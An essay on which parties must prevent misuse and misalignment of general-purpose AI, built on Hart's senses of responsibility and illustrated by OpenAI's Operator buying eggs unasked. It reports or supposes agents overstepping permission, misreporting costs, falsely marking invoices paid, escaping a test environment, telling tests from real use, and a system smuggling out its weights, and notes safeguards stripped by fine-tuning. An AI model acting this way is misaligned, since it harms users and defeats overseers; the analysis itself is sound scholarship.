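# Forward-looking responsibility of developers of general-purpose AI: who must prevent misuse and misalignment

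## General-purpose models, the people who make and use them, and two kinds of harm

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks because its makers trained it on broad data rather than on examples of a single job. The same model may summarise a contract, write software and answer a medical question, and other companies can build it into their own products. It can also cause harm, either because a swindler uses it to write convincing lies or because it does something nobody asked it to do. Who must do what to prevent such harm before anything goes wrong?

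That is a question about forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to bring about or prevent some state of affairs. Backward-looking responsibility is being answerable, blameworthy or liable for what has already happened. English uses the word "responsibility" for both and for other things too, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated its senses. We need to know who is able to act before we can say who has forward-looking responsibility. A general-purpose model passes through several parties between its training and its use, and they differ considerably in what they can do to it.

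### What makes a model general-purpose

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. A modern model consists of a vast array of numbers, called weights, which are set by a training program rather than by hand. The program feeds the model an example, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights so that the next output is slightly closer.

Until recently, most of the AI that regulators dealt with did one job. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), the builder of a task-specific model starts from a task, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay, and trains the model on past cases with known outcomes. The builder of a general-purpose language model instead trains it to fill in words hidden from enormous quantities of text. To do this well across arbitrary text, the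 model has to form an internal representation of how words relate, and that representation can then be used for tasks the model wasn't trained to do.

Harm is harder to prevent with a general-purpose model than with one built for a single task. An evaluator who knows what a loan model is for and what inputs it will get can test it on cases kept back from training, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against, so evaluators use benchmarks, which are sets of questions meant to measure abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the relation between these abilities and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". Results also change with the wording of a request and with any later training. Uses are harder to foresee too, because the developers of a general-purpose model may never hear of most of them, whereas those who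 build a hiring tool usually work with the customer who will use it.

### From training to use

The developer (the "provider" in European legislation) is the organisation that trains a general-purpose model and decides how to test and release it. Training begins with collecting and cleaning data. Pre-training, the word-filling stage, follows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, puts this stage at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the result, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it.

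At this point the developer controls nearly everything and can take some precautions that won't be possible later. For example, it can filter dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the training data. Nobody who later adapts or uses the model can restore an ability it never acquired, though a user can still give it the missing information.

The developer also controls testing, and outsiders can test an unreleased model only as far as the developer allows. Testers need to find out whether the model has a dangerous ability and whether the safeguards around that ability hold. To test the safeguards, developers use red teams, people who attack the model as a criminal would. A real attacker may put in far more effort than a red team can, so the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving red teams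 advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards. Even then, a good result isn't conclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

Developers use many models internally before releasing them. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that the leading developers run their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up their own AI research. The company is then both developer and user, and there is no customer to complain. Outsiders can still be harmed, as when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in 2026 and hacked another company's database.

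Release comes next, and a developer has three main ways of going about it.

Closed release is the most common approach at the frontier. The developer keeps the weights and lets people reach the model through an interface that it controls, either a website or a connection for other companies' software. People usually use a whole system built around the model. ChatGPT, for example, adds a chat window, web access and content filters to the model GPT-5. Because every request passes through the developer's interface, the developer can look for suspicious patterns, ask for proof of age or profession, close an account, or correct the model for everybody at once. None of these measures is fully reliable. Ramakrishnan cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Even a developer who can read requests often knows little about what people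 do with the answers.

A more cautious approach is to give access only to selected users, or to different users in turn. Anthropic first released a powerful recent model to a limited group that included those responsible for critical infrastructure. Staggering access is meant to give defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have the same tool.

The last way to release a model is to publish its weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but can't recall them once they are out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. Once people hold copies on their own machines, the developer can't see what they do with the model, refuse them service or take it back. If the developer discovers a flaw,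 it can publish a corrected version, but the correction helps only those who choose to install it.

Someone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards against harmful requests by training it further on a small number of harmful examples. Doing this to the largest models takes serious computing power and skill, but a group that manages it can post the modified version online, where anyone able to run the model can get it without repeating the work.

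There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. Outside researchers need them for some kinds of safety research, hospitals and public bodies can run an open model without sending their data away, and small companies can adapt it to languages that large developers neglect. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommend publishing the weights last because that step is irreversible. Their example is Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners examined the model first, Z.AI then gave wider access through an interface, and it published the weights only after the safety evaluations. This is partly a company's account of its own conduct, but the sequence makes sense regardless, since every step before the last can be reversed.

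Weights can also get out without the developer releasing them, if a thief or a disloyal employee copies them. The developer is then in much the same position as if it had published them, so guarding the weights should be one of its precautions against harm.

After a model is released, it may be changed by a modifier, an organisation that alters another's model, for example by training it further on its own data (fine-tuning). The modifier can work on downloaded weights or, if the developer allows it, through the developer's interface, where the developer can monitor the process and stop it. Modification doesn't require the modifier to know how the original model was made or the developer to know the modifier's aims. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even well-intentioned modifiers can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ordinary, harmless data.

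A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, such as a shop that runs a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model. The deployer can write the standing instructions the model receives. It also chooses which files, tools and accounts to connect, who may use the system, and whether an employee must approve an action before it takes effect. If the deployer reaches the model through an interface, it can't inspect the weights, and it relies largely on the developer to disclose how the model was trained and tested.

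Users have the least control, but only they decide what to ask for and what to do with the result. One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, both develops the models behind ChatGPT and deploys ChatGPT itself.

### Misuse, misalignment and ordinary error

Misuse is when a person uses a model to do wrong. Suppose a man asks a model for fifty letters in the style of a bank, each telling an elderly customer to confirm a password, and then mails them. The model has produced what he wanted, and he is the one committing fraud.

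A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that neither its developer nor its user intended. Suppose a builders' merchant tells an AI agent (a model set up to act on a computer as well as answer questions) to clear a backlog of unpaid invoices. The agent marks them all as paid without paying any suppliers. This clears the backlog, but in a way that neither the merchant nor the developer wanted.

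In a slightly different case, the agent pays the invoices properly but pays one twice, because the supplier sent the same bill under two numbers and nothing in the files showed it. Money is misspent here too, but this is an ordinary error.

Shah and colleagues define misalignment as a system's "knowingly" causing harm against the developer's intent, but by "knowingly" they mean much less than human knowledge. Their test is whether the reason for the harmful output is intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic reason lies in the model or its training, so one could in principle predict the output from the system itself, if necessary by reading the model's internal activity. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. Their example is a system that tells a joke about death, harmless in most company, to a user who is at a funeral and hasn't said so. If the merchant's agent falsified the books because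 its training had rewarded finishing tasks by any means, the reason is intrinsic and the case is misalignment. The reason for the double payment was extrinsic, because the agent had no means of finding the fact that caused it.

An advantage of this test is that nobody needs to decide whether a model has a mind. But it is broad. Both a lending model biased against a minority and a chatbot that flatters its users count as misaligned. It also handles plain incompetence poorly. If the agent adds up a column wrongly, the cause is inside the model, yet few people would say that it was pursuing an unintended aim. The short definition handles this case better, since nothing in the system registered that the total was wrong.

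Misuse differs from error in the person's intention. A nurse who types in the wrong body weight and receives the wrong dose has made a mistake, not misused the model. Shah and colleagues add that misuse must go against the developer's intent. A company planning its own safeguards would naturally assume this, but an account of duties is better without that condition. Otherwise, a developer content to see its model used for fraud would have no misuse to prevent.

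The two kinds of harm can occur together. A misaligned system might, for example, enlist a criminal to smuggle out its weights. They should still be treated separately, because different people are in a position to help with each. Misuse involves a choice by someone other than the developer, and the same text may be innocent or criminal depending on who uses it, so someone has to pay attention to the user and the setting. Misalignment originates in the model, so the people who trained or retrained it are the ones who can address its source. Others can still limit the damage, as the merchant could have done by letting the agent prepare payments but not alter the accounts.

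### Legal terms

Much of the argument about these duties uses the language of tort law, the rules under which an injured person can sue for compensation. The most general tort claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a customer who follows the advice falls ill. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the customer must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the illness. A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. The developer might have breached it by skipping a test that a careful company would have run. To prove causation, the customer must show that they would have stayed well had the developer taken proper care, and that the lapse is closely enough connected to the illness for a court to count it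 as a cause, which often depends on whether harm of that sort was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law protects people against purely financial loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, which matters for AI because its harms are often of these kinds.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. Under this rule, the customer would not have to identify the missing test, and a developer who had taken every sensible precaution would still have to pay. Product liability makes the makers and sellers of a defective product liable for the harm it causes. It is strict in some respects and closer to negligence in others. The injured person can often sue any business in the chain of sale and leave the businesses to settle who finally pays. Product liability is narrower than negligence because it applies only to products that someone has sold or distributed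 commercially, so it may not cover a model that escapes from a company's internal tests.

All of these are forms of liability after harm, since there is no case until somebody has been injured. Other rules apply before harm. A legislature might require a developer to test for certain dangers, publish a safety plan or report incidents, and a regulator could then penalise a developer that failed to do so even if nobody was harmed. Negligence has features of both. The developer has a duty to take reasonable care from the day it starts work, but it may learn what reasonable care required only when a court decides the matter, after someone has been hurt.

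## Hart's four senses of responsibility

In the postscript to *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), H. L. A. Hart tells a six-sentence story about a drunken sea captain, using "responsible" or a related word in every sentence. Deborah G. Johnson reproduces it in full in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility: Anglo-American Perspectives*. As captain, X "was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew". He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship with everyone aboard. Some people thought he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. X always maintained that the exceptional winter storms were responsible, but a criminal court found him responsible for his negligent conduct, and a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property. Hart adds that X is morally responsible for many deaths.

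English speakers easily understand all these uses of "responsible", even though a captain and a storm can't be responsible in quite the same way. Hart sorted the uses into four senses.

Role-responsibility covers the duties attached to a position or task. A captain has it for the people on board, and a mother for her child. Someone has a role-responsibility if they occupy a position that carries the relevant duty, regardless of what has happened since.

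Causal responsibility means having brought something about. Storms can have it as well as people, so X's excuse made sense even if nobody accepted it. Nearly every event has many causes. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. If the ship would have survived the storm with a sober captain, and calm weather with a drunken one, then the storm and the drinking both caused the wreck.

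Liability-responsibility means meeting the conditions for punishment, blame or payment. Legal liability depends on the rules of each legal system, so the same conduct may lead to prison in one country and only damages in another. Statutes don't define moral blame, but Johnson reasonably suggests that a person is typically blameworthy if they could understand and control what they were doing, did something they weren't supposed to do, and thereby caused harm.

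Capacity-responsibility is the ability to understand what is required and to act on it. The doctors were judging whether X had this ability. The answer depends on the state of his mind at the time and would have been the same if the ship had reached port.

Each sense can apply where the others don't. A storm that sinks a ship is causally responsible for the loss and has no other kind of responsibility. A sane passenger has capacity-responsibility, but no duty to navigate and no part in causing the wreck. A shipping company may have to pay for its captain's negligence even if it broke no duty of its own, because the law often holds employers liable for their employees' wrongs. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes that this vicarious liability can arise without any causal contribution. A captain who becomes delirious while the ship is docked keeps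 his role until someone relieves him, though he can't perform it, has caused no harm and owes no damages.

The senses are connected in practice, since courts and neighbours usually blame people for harm they caused by neglecting their duties. According to Gardner's *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008), Hart regarded such connections as contingent and thought they explained how one word came to have so many uses, but that each use can be understood separately.

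### Responsibility before anything happens

Causal responsibility can't exist until something has happened. Legal liability usually can't either, though it doesn't always require harm. Section 220 of the British *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894* made it an offence for a ship's master, through drunkenness, to do anything tending to the ship's immediate loss. A master could commit this offence even if the ship got home safely, but he had to do or neglect something first. Capacity can exist in advance, but it doesn't determine what anyone should do.

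Role-responsibility exists before any harm occurs and does specify what people should do. X had a duty to protect his passengers from the moment they came aboard, before he started drinking, so he ought to have stayed sober. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, a study of how people judge causes, discusses a siege in which police marksmen killed a barrister. Before anyone fired, the police already had a responsibility to safeguard the lives of bystanders, relatives and officers. An inquiry into the death would look back at how well they had met it.

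A role may require more than effort. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, argues that a captain is responsible for getting the ship and the people on it safely to their destination, not just for trying. On this view, a captain who does everything right and still loses the ship has failed to achieve what the role required, even if he deserves no blame. The distinction between achieving an outcome and trying to achieve it matters for companies that promise to "aim" at safety.

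### Thirty-one dollars of eggs

A small incident from February 2025 involves a developer, a user and an AI agent, and the four senses give different answers about each.

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler tried it for The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and supplied an address. Operator needed Fowler's logins to search the grocery sites, and Fowler didn't think at the time about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

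Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead it switched to the delivery service Instacart, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, Fowler got a phone alert about a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 without asking for permission, and delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Operator wrongly reported the total as $19.68. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the purchase to 7 February.

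All three parties helped cause the purchase. Operator placed the order, OpenAI had built Operator and sold access to it, and Fowler had provided the logins. The purchase would not have happened without all three actions. But causal responsibility alone doesn't distinguish a company that released an unreliable shopping agent from a customer who trusted it.

Their roles differ more, because OpenAI had taken on the job of guarding against mistaken purchases. Two weeks earlier, its *Operator System Card* (2025), an account of the agent's tests and safeguards, had listed buying the wrong product as a risk. OpenAI found 13 errors when it ran the agent without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks. Five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including a wrong item in a food delivery. OpenAI's main remedy was to have the agent ask the user before finishing a purchase or sending an email.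 On a separate set of 607 tasks, the agent asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

The Operator agent also had standing instructions to ask for final confirmation before submitting purchases. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes these instructions, which another researcher had obtained.

Fowler's role is harder to define. On some sensitive sites, such as email services, OpenAI made users supervise the agent by having it pause whenever the user became inactive. On Instacart, the agent carried on after Fowler had left. Because a confirmation step is meant to spare users from watching every click, it would be odd to say that Fowler had a duty to watch.

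As for liability, Fowler's article mentions no legal claim. OpenAI told the newspaper that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. That admits a failure but doesn't settle whether OpenAI owed Fowler money. A negligence claim would be difficult because Fowler lost only money, and a contract claim would depend on OpenAI's terms. Moral blame is easier to assign. OpenAI knew that the agent sometimes skipped the question and released it anyway, though as a preview for a limited group of users. Some blame seems fair, but not much, because the loss was only $31. Operator has no money and no legal personality, so nobody could sue it.

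Fowler and OpenAI's staff clearly had capacity, since they could all understand what a purchase was and how to prevent one. Operator is a harder case. It asked for confirmation most of the time in tests, so in some thin sense it could register the instruction and act on it. Capacity-responsibility requires more, because it is supposed to make someone a fit subject for blame. Gardner thinks the basic requirement is the ability to explain oneself by giving reasons, as a justification or an excuse. The reasons can be bad, provided they are intelligible as reasons.

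A language model can produce an explanation of that form on request. The explanation would be evidence of capacity only if its reasons were the ones that guided the purchase. Fowler reconstructed the steps Operator took but could not determine why it took the last one.

### Vincent's six senses

In his story, Hart also writes that X behaved "quite irresponsibly" and "was not a responsible person". These remarks about X's character don't fit well under any of the four senses. Vincent (2009), in *On the Relevance of Neuroscience to Criminal Responsibility*, therefore adds virtue-responsibility, the quality of a dependable person who takes their duties seriously. In Vincent's version of the story, a normally dependable captain named Smith drinks himself into a stupor on one voyage. Smith's employer will probably have to pay, because the families' claims far exceed Smith's insurance.

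Vincent's *Responsibility: Distinguishing Virtue from Capacity* (2009) uses the example of two children to separate virtue from capacity, which are easy to confuse. Jane, who is eight, has the virtue because she does her homework and looks out for her brother, but she lacks the full capacity and is too young for anyone to blame her much when she misbehaves. John, who is 17, is capable of behaving well but doesn't, so he lacks the virtue. A record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of capacity, including for an AI agent that usually asks before buying something. A test score can't establish that the agent has virtue either, because Vincent's virtue also requires an earnest willingness to do right.

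Vincent's other addition is outcome-responsibility, which means that an outcome is attributable to someone as their doing, in a way that makes them blameworthy. Vincent thinks that Hart's causal sense mixed this up with plain causation. To get from "Smith caused the wreck" to "Smith is to blame for the wreck", we also need to know what Smith ought to have done, so outcome-responsibility depends on both causal responsibility and role-responsibility. In the egg example, everyone can agree that OpenAI helped cause the purchase and still disagree about blame, because they disagree about what a company must do before releasing a shopping agent. Vincent (2011) uses these links in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* to trace disputes about responsibility to their sources.

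Capacity affects the other senses too. When a person has an epileptic seizure, we don't normally treat their movements as actions. But Vincent points out that the person may have had a duty to take medication or, if medication doesn't work, not to drive. Lack of control at the critical moment doesn't cancel an earlier duty. Similarly, an AI developer may have no chance to intervene while an agent clicks through a checkout, but it decides beforehand how to train the agent, what to let it do and whether to release it.

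### Tasks and duties in Porter's version

Porter and colleagues at the University of York adapted Hart's scheme for accidents involving AI. They keep causal responsibility and legal liability, and add moral responsibility as a separate sense. Someone is morally responsible for an event if they caused it voluntarily and could have foreseen the consequences. They deserve blame if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe each other.

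Porter and colleagues also divide role-responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. A task is an assigned job or function, and an AI system can have one. Operator had the task of asking the user before it bought anything, but on their account it had no duty to ask, because an AI system is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. A company can have all three. This division prevents a common way of evading responsibility. OpenAI could give Operator the task of checking with the user, but OpenAI would keep any duty it had to make sure the checking worked.

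Capacity-responsibility disappears from their list because they take it for granted in human beings. I doubt that it has really gone.

They argue that AI systems have no duties because these systems act involuntarily and can't choose to do otherwise, which is in effect a claim about capacity. Someone who thinks a future system could choose would have to argue that it has this capacity.

The York framework also includes criteria for assigning roles reasonably. A role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Expecting someone in a self-driving car to take over instantly does not meet the achievability criterion. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver carried criminal liability. The driver had been negligent, but Porter and colleagues point to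 well-documented engineering failures for which Uber faced no charge. Blaming Fowler for leaving the keyboard would be a much milder version of the same mistake.

### Where a developer's role comes from

Hart could rely on his readers to know the duties of a captain like X, because other people had worked them out over generations. Statutes had long punished masters who endangered their ships by drinking. Richard Dein, a retired US Coast Guard officer, told the boating magazine Soundings that in American law the master's responsibility for passengers and crew grew out of court rulings.

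Developers of general-purpose models have inherited much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) observes that conventions about a new technology take time to emerge, and people are unsure of their obligations in the meantime. It gives the example of a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. Nobody would accept that excuse today, but it is less clear that he was negligent when hardly anyone had experience of worms. *What's my role?* lists unassigned duties, along with duplicated and uncommunicated ones, among the ways role-responsibility can fail. If no one has assigned developers a role, a step is missing from Vincent's route from causing harm to being to blame for it.

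Voluntary undertaking is one way to fill the gap. A developer that publishes a safety commitment publicly takes on a task, much as a captain does by accepting command. OpenAI's system card is a good example because it is specific, came before the harm and was written by people who knew the system. OpenAI also acted on it afterwards, telling The Washington Post that it was making the confirmation requirements stricter. It later reported that a newer version of Operator asked for confirmation 94% of the time overall and in every financial transaction it tested.

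However, the company chooses what to promise. OpenAI wrote that it would "aim to have the model ask", and published a success rate below 100%. That sounds like a commitment to try, whereas Adams's captain has to get the ship home. Promises about one product also needn't extend to the next. When OpenAI combined Operator's abilities with others in a new agent in July 2025, it wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it was building on Operator's controls, but that was a new decision. More seriously, if undertakings were the only source of duty, a developer could avoid all duties by publishing nothing.

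Assignment by law doesn't have this defect, since a statute binds even companies unwilling to promise anything. Porter and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which requires producers of high-risk systems to assess them before deployment. Law can also make a role precise and public. However, a law applies only within its jurisdiction, and legislators tend to act after a technology is in use. They also need a reason to assign a duty to developers rather than users or others. If that reason is good, it was presumably good before the statute passed, just as a captain ought to have stayed sober before a statute required it.

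This suggests that the role comes from the activity. A captain takes people out to sea, where they depend on his judgement and can't easily get off. Anyone who does that has to be careful, whether or not a statute or contract mentions it. Vincent agrees that duties have sources other than formal positions, including ordinary decency, and cites the philosopher Robert Goodin's view that people's differing abilities largely explain who gets which task. Similarly, Porter and colleagues describe the standard of care in negligence law as that of a reasonable person carrying out the same function, so it applies to anyone who takes up that function.

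There are two serious objections to relying so much on the activity. The first is that the duty would be vague. A court can ask experienced captains what a reasonable captain does, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and all of them might be careless in the same way. The second is that the duty could grow without limit, because a developer contributes causally to everything anyone does with its model. A steelmaker also contributes to what people do with knives made from its steel, but it doesn't have to supervise how every knife is used.

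The York criteria help somewhat with both, because they rule out duties that a developer couldn't perform and direct effort towards the more harmful risks. It seems best to treat the activity as the reason developers have a role at all, and undertakings and statutes as ways of specifying what that role requires. OpenAI would have owed Fowler some protection against unwanted purchases even if it had published nothing, because it sold an agent that could spend its users' money and had seen that agent order the wrong food. The system card specified the form of protection to expect, which was a question to the user before checkout.

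Operator is a fairly easy case because OpenAI built it for tasks like shopping and ran the service itself. If another company had built the shopping agent on a general-purpose OpenAI model, OpenAI would have trained the model and the other company would have let it use a customer's credit card. The two companies would have different knowledge and different controls. Each would have a role, but the company that connected the model to the checkout would be better placed to add the confirmation step.

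## Forward-looking responsibility and its relation to blame

When a company builds a shopping agent on a developer's model, both have a role in preventing unwanted purchases. We still need to know what this role obliges them to achieve, and what follows if they neglect it and nothing goes wrong. Philosophers have studied both questions, mostly in the cases of parents, commanders and public officials.

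### Seeing to it

In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), Robert Goodin distinguishes two kinds of requirement of the form "A ought to see to it that X". In a duty, a word he uses more narrowly than ordinary English does, X is a specific action of A's own, such as running a particular test on Friday. In a task-responsibility, X is a state of affairs, and A may choose how to bring it about.

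His example is an owner's responsibility for seeing that a dog is fed. The owner may fill the bowl, a neighbour may do it, or the dog may find food in a dustbin. But the owner has to make sure that some process is getting the dog fed, check from time to time that it still works, and change it if it stops working. An owner who never checks is irresponsible even if the dog happens to eat well.

A developer could be responsible in this way for making sure that its shopping agent never spends money without permission. It could meet this responsibility by training the agent to ask, or by adding ordinary software that blocks every payment until the user clicks a button. But the developer has to keep checking the safeguard after release, because a new version of the model or a redesigned shopping site may break it.

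This freedom over means is useful when a technology changes quickly. A company whose only duty is to run a named benchmark fulfills that duty by running it, even if everybody knows the benchmark no longer detects anything. A company responsible for an outcome would have to find a better test. The drawback is that outsiders can't check whether a company has done enough as easily as they can check whether it ran a test.

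The state of affairs someone is responsible for can include other people's conduct. Goodin gives the example of a police officer, whose job is to see to it that people don't commit crimes. Preventing misuse is a responsibility of this sort. A developer hasn't necessarily failed in it whenever someone gets a dishonest letter out of its model, just as the police haven't necessarily failed in their job whenever someone steals a bicycle.

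Someone with a task-responsibility can also delegate the work. *Moral Responsibilities and Duties*, a blog essay on Goodin's theory, uses the example of a captain who hands tasks to others but must still see to it that they act properly. A developer may likewise hire an outside red team, or rely on a deployer to keep a content filter switched on, but it must check whether the red team was competent and the filter is running. If it hires a second firm to do the checking, it must supervise that firm too, so it always keeps some of the responsibility.

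Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, adopt this account as their definition of forward-looking responsibility. In earlier work, van de Poel also recognised a second forward-looking kind, a virtue much like Vincent's virtue-responsibility. Adams adds that someone with this virtue weighs risks to others and prepares in advance to put things right. A company without this virtue might meet every obligation on its list because it fears a fine, and then ignore a danger that nobody has listed. The virtue would be valuable in that situation, but an outsider can't readily demand or verify it, so most of the argument about developers concerns obligations.

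### Results and effort

Adams thinks people usually need each other to promise results, not just effort. He imagines Ed, a building contractor who agrees to finish a college dormitory by 15 August. Ed manages the work sensibly, but an unlikely run of strikes, accidents and bad weather leaves it far from finished. Ed isn't to blame, but he still owes the college an explanation and an apology, and may have to accept a lower payment. Adams considers this fair because Ed was free to run the project his own way, stood to profit from it, and knew the college was counting on him.

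Van de Poel and Sand, by contrast, put the most weight on whether the person has seen to it that the outcome occurs, in Goodin's sense of setting up a process, watching it and correcting it. They accept that someone can do all this and still not get the outcome, and they think such a person has met the obligation. Adams would say that the role required more. Neither side would blame Ed, so they disagree mainly about what the person owes afterwards.

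Whether a developer could owe a particular result depends on how much of the outcome it controls. It could reasonably guarantee that its model won't make purchases without the user's approval, since a software lock can block them all. But it couldn't reasonably guarantee that nobody will ever use the model for fraud, because that depends on the choices of millions of strangers.

Goodin's category of "receding-target" responsibility fits the second case. It is a responsibility to pursue an ideal nobody can fully attain, so people should be judged by how far they have got towards it. A developer can have this kind of responsibility for preventing fraud. It then can't excuse itself by pointing out that some fraud is inevitable, because it still has to explain why there is as much as there is.

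However, a responsibility should not be reduced to a duty of effort just because it is difficult to fulfil. A hospital that lets an agent edit patients' records needs the records to stay accurate, and it gains little from knowing that the developer tried. Adams points out that promising a result can be irresponsible when the odds are heavily against achieving it. A developer in that position should tell the hospital not to use the agent to edit records.

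### Blame for a neglected task

Blame often depends on what someone should have been doing beforehand, as Vincent's example of the drunken captain showed. Goodin supports this with the case of a child who dies after long neglect by the mother. The neighbours could see what was happening, while a Health Visitor, an official whose job includes checking on infants, failed to make a cursory visit that might have revealed it. Goodin thinks most of us hold the Health Visitor more responsible than the neighbours, because detecting neglect was the official's job. If negligence depended only on the size of the harm and the chance of causing it, the neighbours would be more negligent, because they had better evidence for longer.

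The example shows that having the job makes a difference, though some readers will think that neighbours who watch a child starve deserve at least as much blame. A user who reads someone's boast online about getting round a model's safeguards may know more that day than the developer's security staff. But if no one reports the method and someone uses it to do harm, we would still ask first what the security staff were doing.

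The theory also explains why some excuses work better than others. In another of Goodin's examples, a guard fails to search the corridor where terrorists have hidden a bomb. He has a fairly good excuse if he justifiably believed that a colleague was covering that corridor, and a worse one if he thought a large bomb was improbable. Developers and deployers can both use the better excuse if each assumes that the other has tested a system for a certain danger. Telling them in advance who must run the test makes it more likely to happen, and nobody can plausibly claim confusion if it doesn't.

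People can deserve blame without having a special role. The terrorists in the example hold no office that forbids bombing, but Goodin says they breach everyone's general duty not to harm others. A developer has that duty too, so it can deserve blame for recklessly releasing a dangerous product even if nobody has specified its tasks.

### Two developers who skip a test

Imagine two companies, Alder and Birch, each about to release an agent that can reorganise files on a customer's computer. Both have scheduled a week of testing to find out whether the agent deletes files when an instruction is ambiguous, and both cancel it to meet a launch date. The two agents have the same flaw. A museum asks Alder's agent to "clear out the old catalogue" and loses twenty years of records. None of Birch's customers happens to give a similar instruction.

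The companies had the same forward-looking responsibility at launch. Each should have made sure that its agent wouldn't destroy customers' files, and each dropped the process for checking this. Goodin holds that the charge of irresponsibility applies even when the right outcome is due to luck, so Birch deserves it as much as Alder does.

A year later, Alder has helped to cause a loss and may have to pay for it, while Birch has injured nobody, so a negligence claim against it would have no claimant. It is less clear whether Alder deserves more blame. Van de Poel and Sand discuss the principle, which goes back to Thomas Nagel's work on moral luck, that people are blameworthy only for what is within their control. Neither company controlled what the museum would type. If the principle is right, both are equally to blame for cancelling the test, and Alder's extra burden is a matter of compensation.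 Many people nevertheless find it natural to blame a drunk driver who kills someone more than one who gets home safely.

We don't need to settle that to know what the two companies should do next. Alder has to stop its agent from deleting more files, warn its other customers and help the museum recover what it can. Birch still has the responsibility it neglected, and once it hears about the museum, it has a strong reason to run the cancelled test immediately. A year without accidents doesn't end that responsibility, because the agent is still on people's computers.

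A third company, Cedar, ran the test competently, found nothing, and later discovered that its agent had deleted a customer's files because of a fault the test couldn't reveal. Cedar seems to have met its earlier obligation, but it now has new ones. Adams borrows a case from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré in which a driver hits a pedestrian who darts into the road and is entirely at fault. The driver must stop, call an ambulance and give what help he can. A bystander ought to help too, but the driver's duty is stronger. Adams explains the driver's duty as an extension of the one drivers have all along to protect other people from their driving. Cedar's duty to help its customer extends its earlier duty of protection in the same way.

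Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, draws a similar conclusion from a comparison with parenthood. If a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise, check whether the cousin is hurt and help clean up, even if they couldn't have stopped it. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, would have misunderstood something about being parents. Goetze thinks people who create autonomous systems must take responsibility for harm in the same way, even when they aren't blameworthy.

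Fault can also create duties, often more demanding ones, as it does for Alder. But people can have duties without being at fault, and the person at fault isn't always the one who should act. For example, an arsonist is to blame for a fire, but we want the fire brigade to put it out.

### Young's social connection model

Alder, Birch and Cedar each have a definite task, but many harms come from the ordinary and often lawful activity of very large numbers of people. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young studied such harms, especially the exploitation of workers in clothing factories. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) explains Young's theory and applies it to AI.

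Young starts with what she calls the liability model, in which we identify the people whose actions caused a harm and hold them responsible for it. This works well when there is a clear culprit. In the clothing trade, however, almost everyone has an excuse. Shoppers don't know how the factory treats its workers. Managers carry out orders, and owners say competitors would undercut them if they paid more. Poor states say stricter labour laws would drive the factories elsewhere. These excuses are sometimes partly true, but nothing changes if we accept them all.

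Young's social connection model therefore supplements liability with a shared, forward-looking responsibility. Everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice, or benefits from them, has a responsibility to work with others to change those processes. Their shares vary with their power over the processes, the privilege they gain from them, their interest in changing them and their ability to act together. Young gives even the exploited workers a share, because they know the conditions best and have the strongest motive to organise, though they often need help from people with more money and influence.

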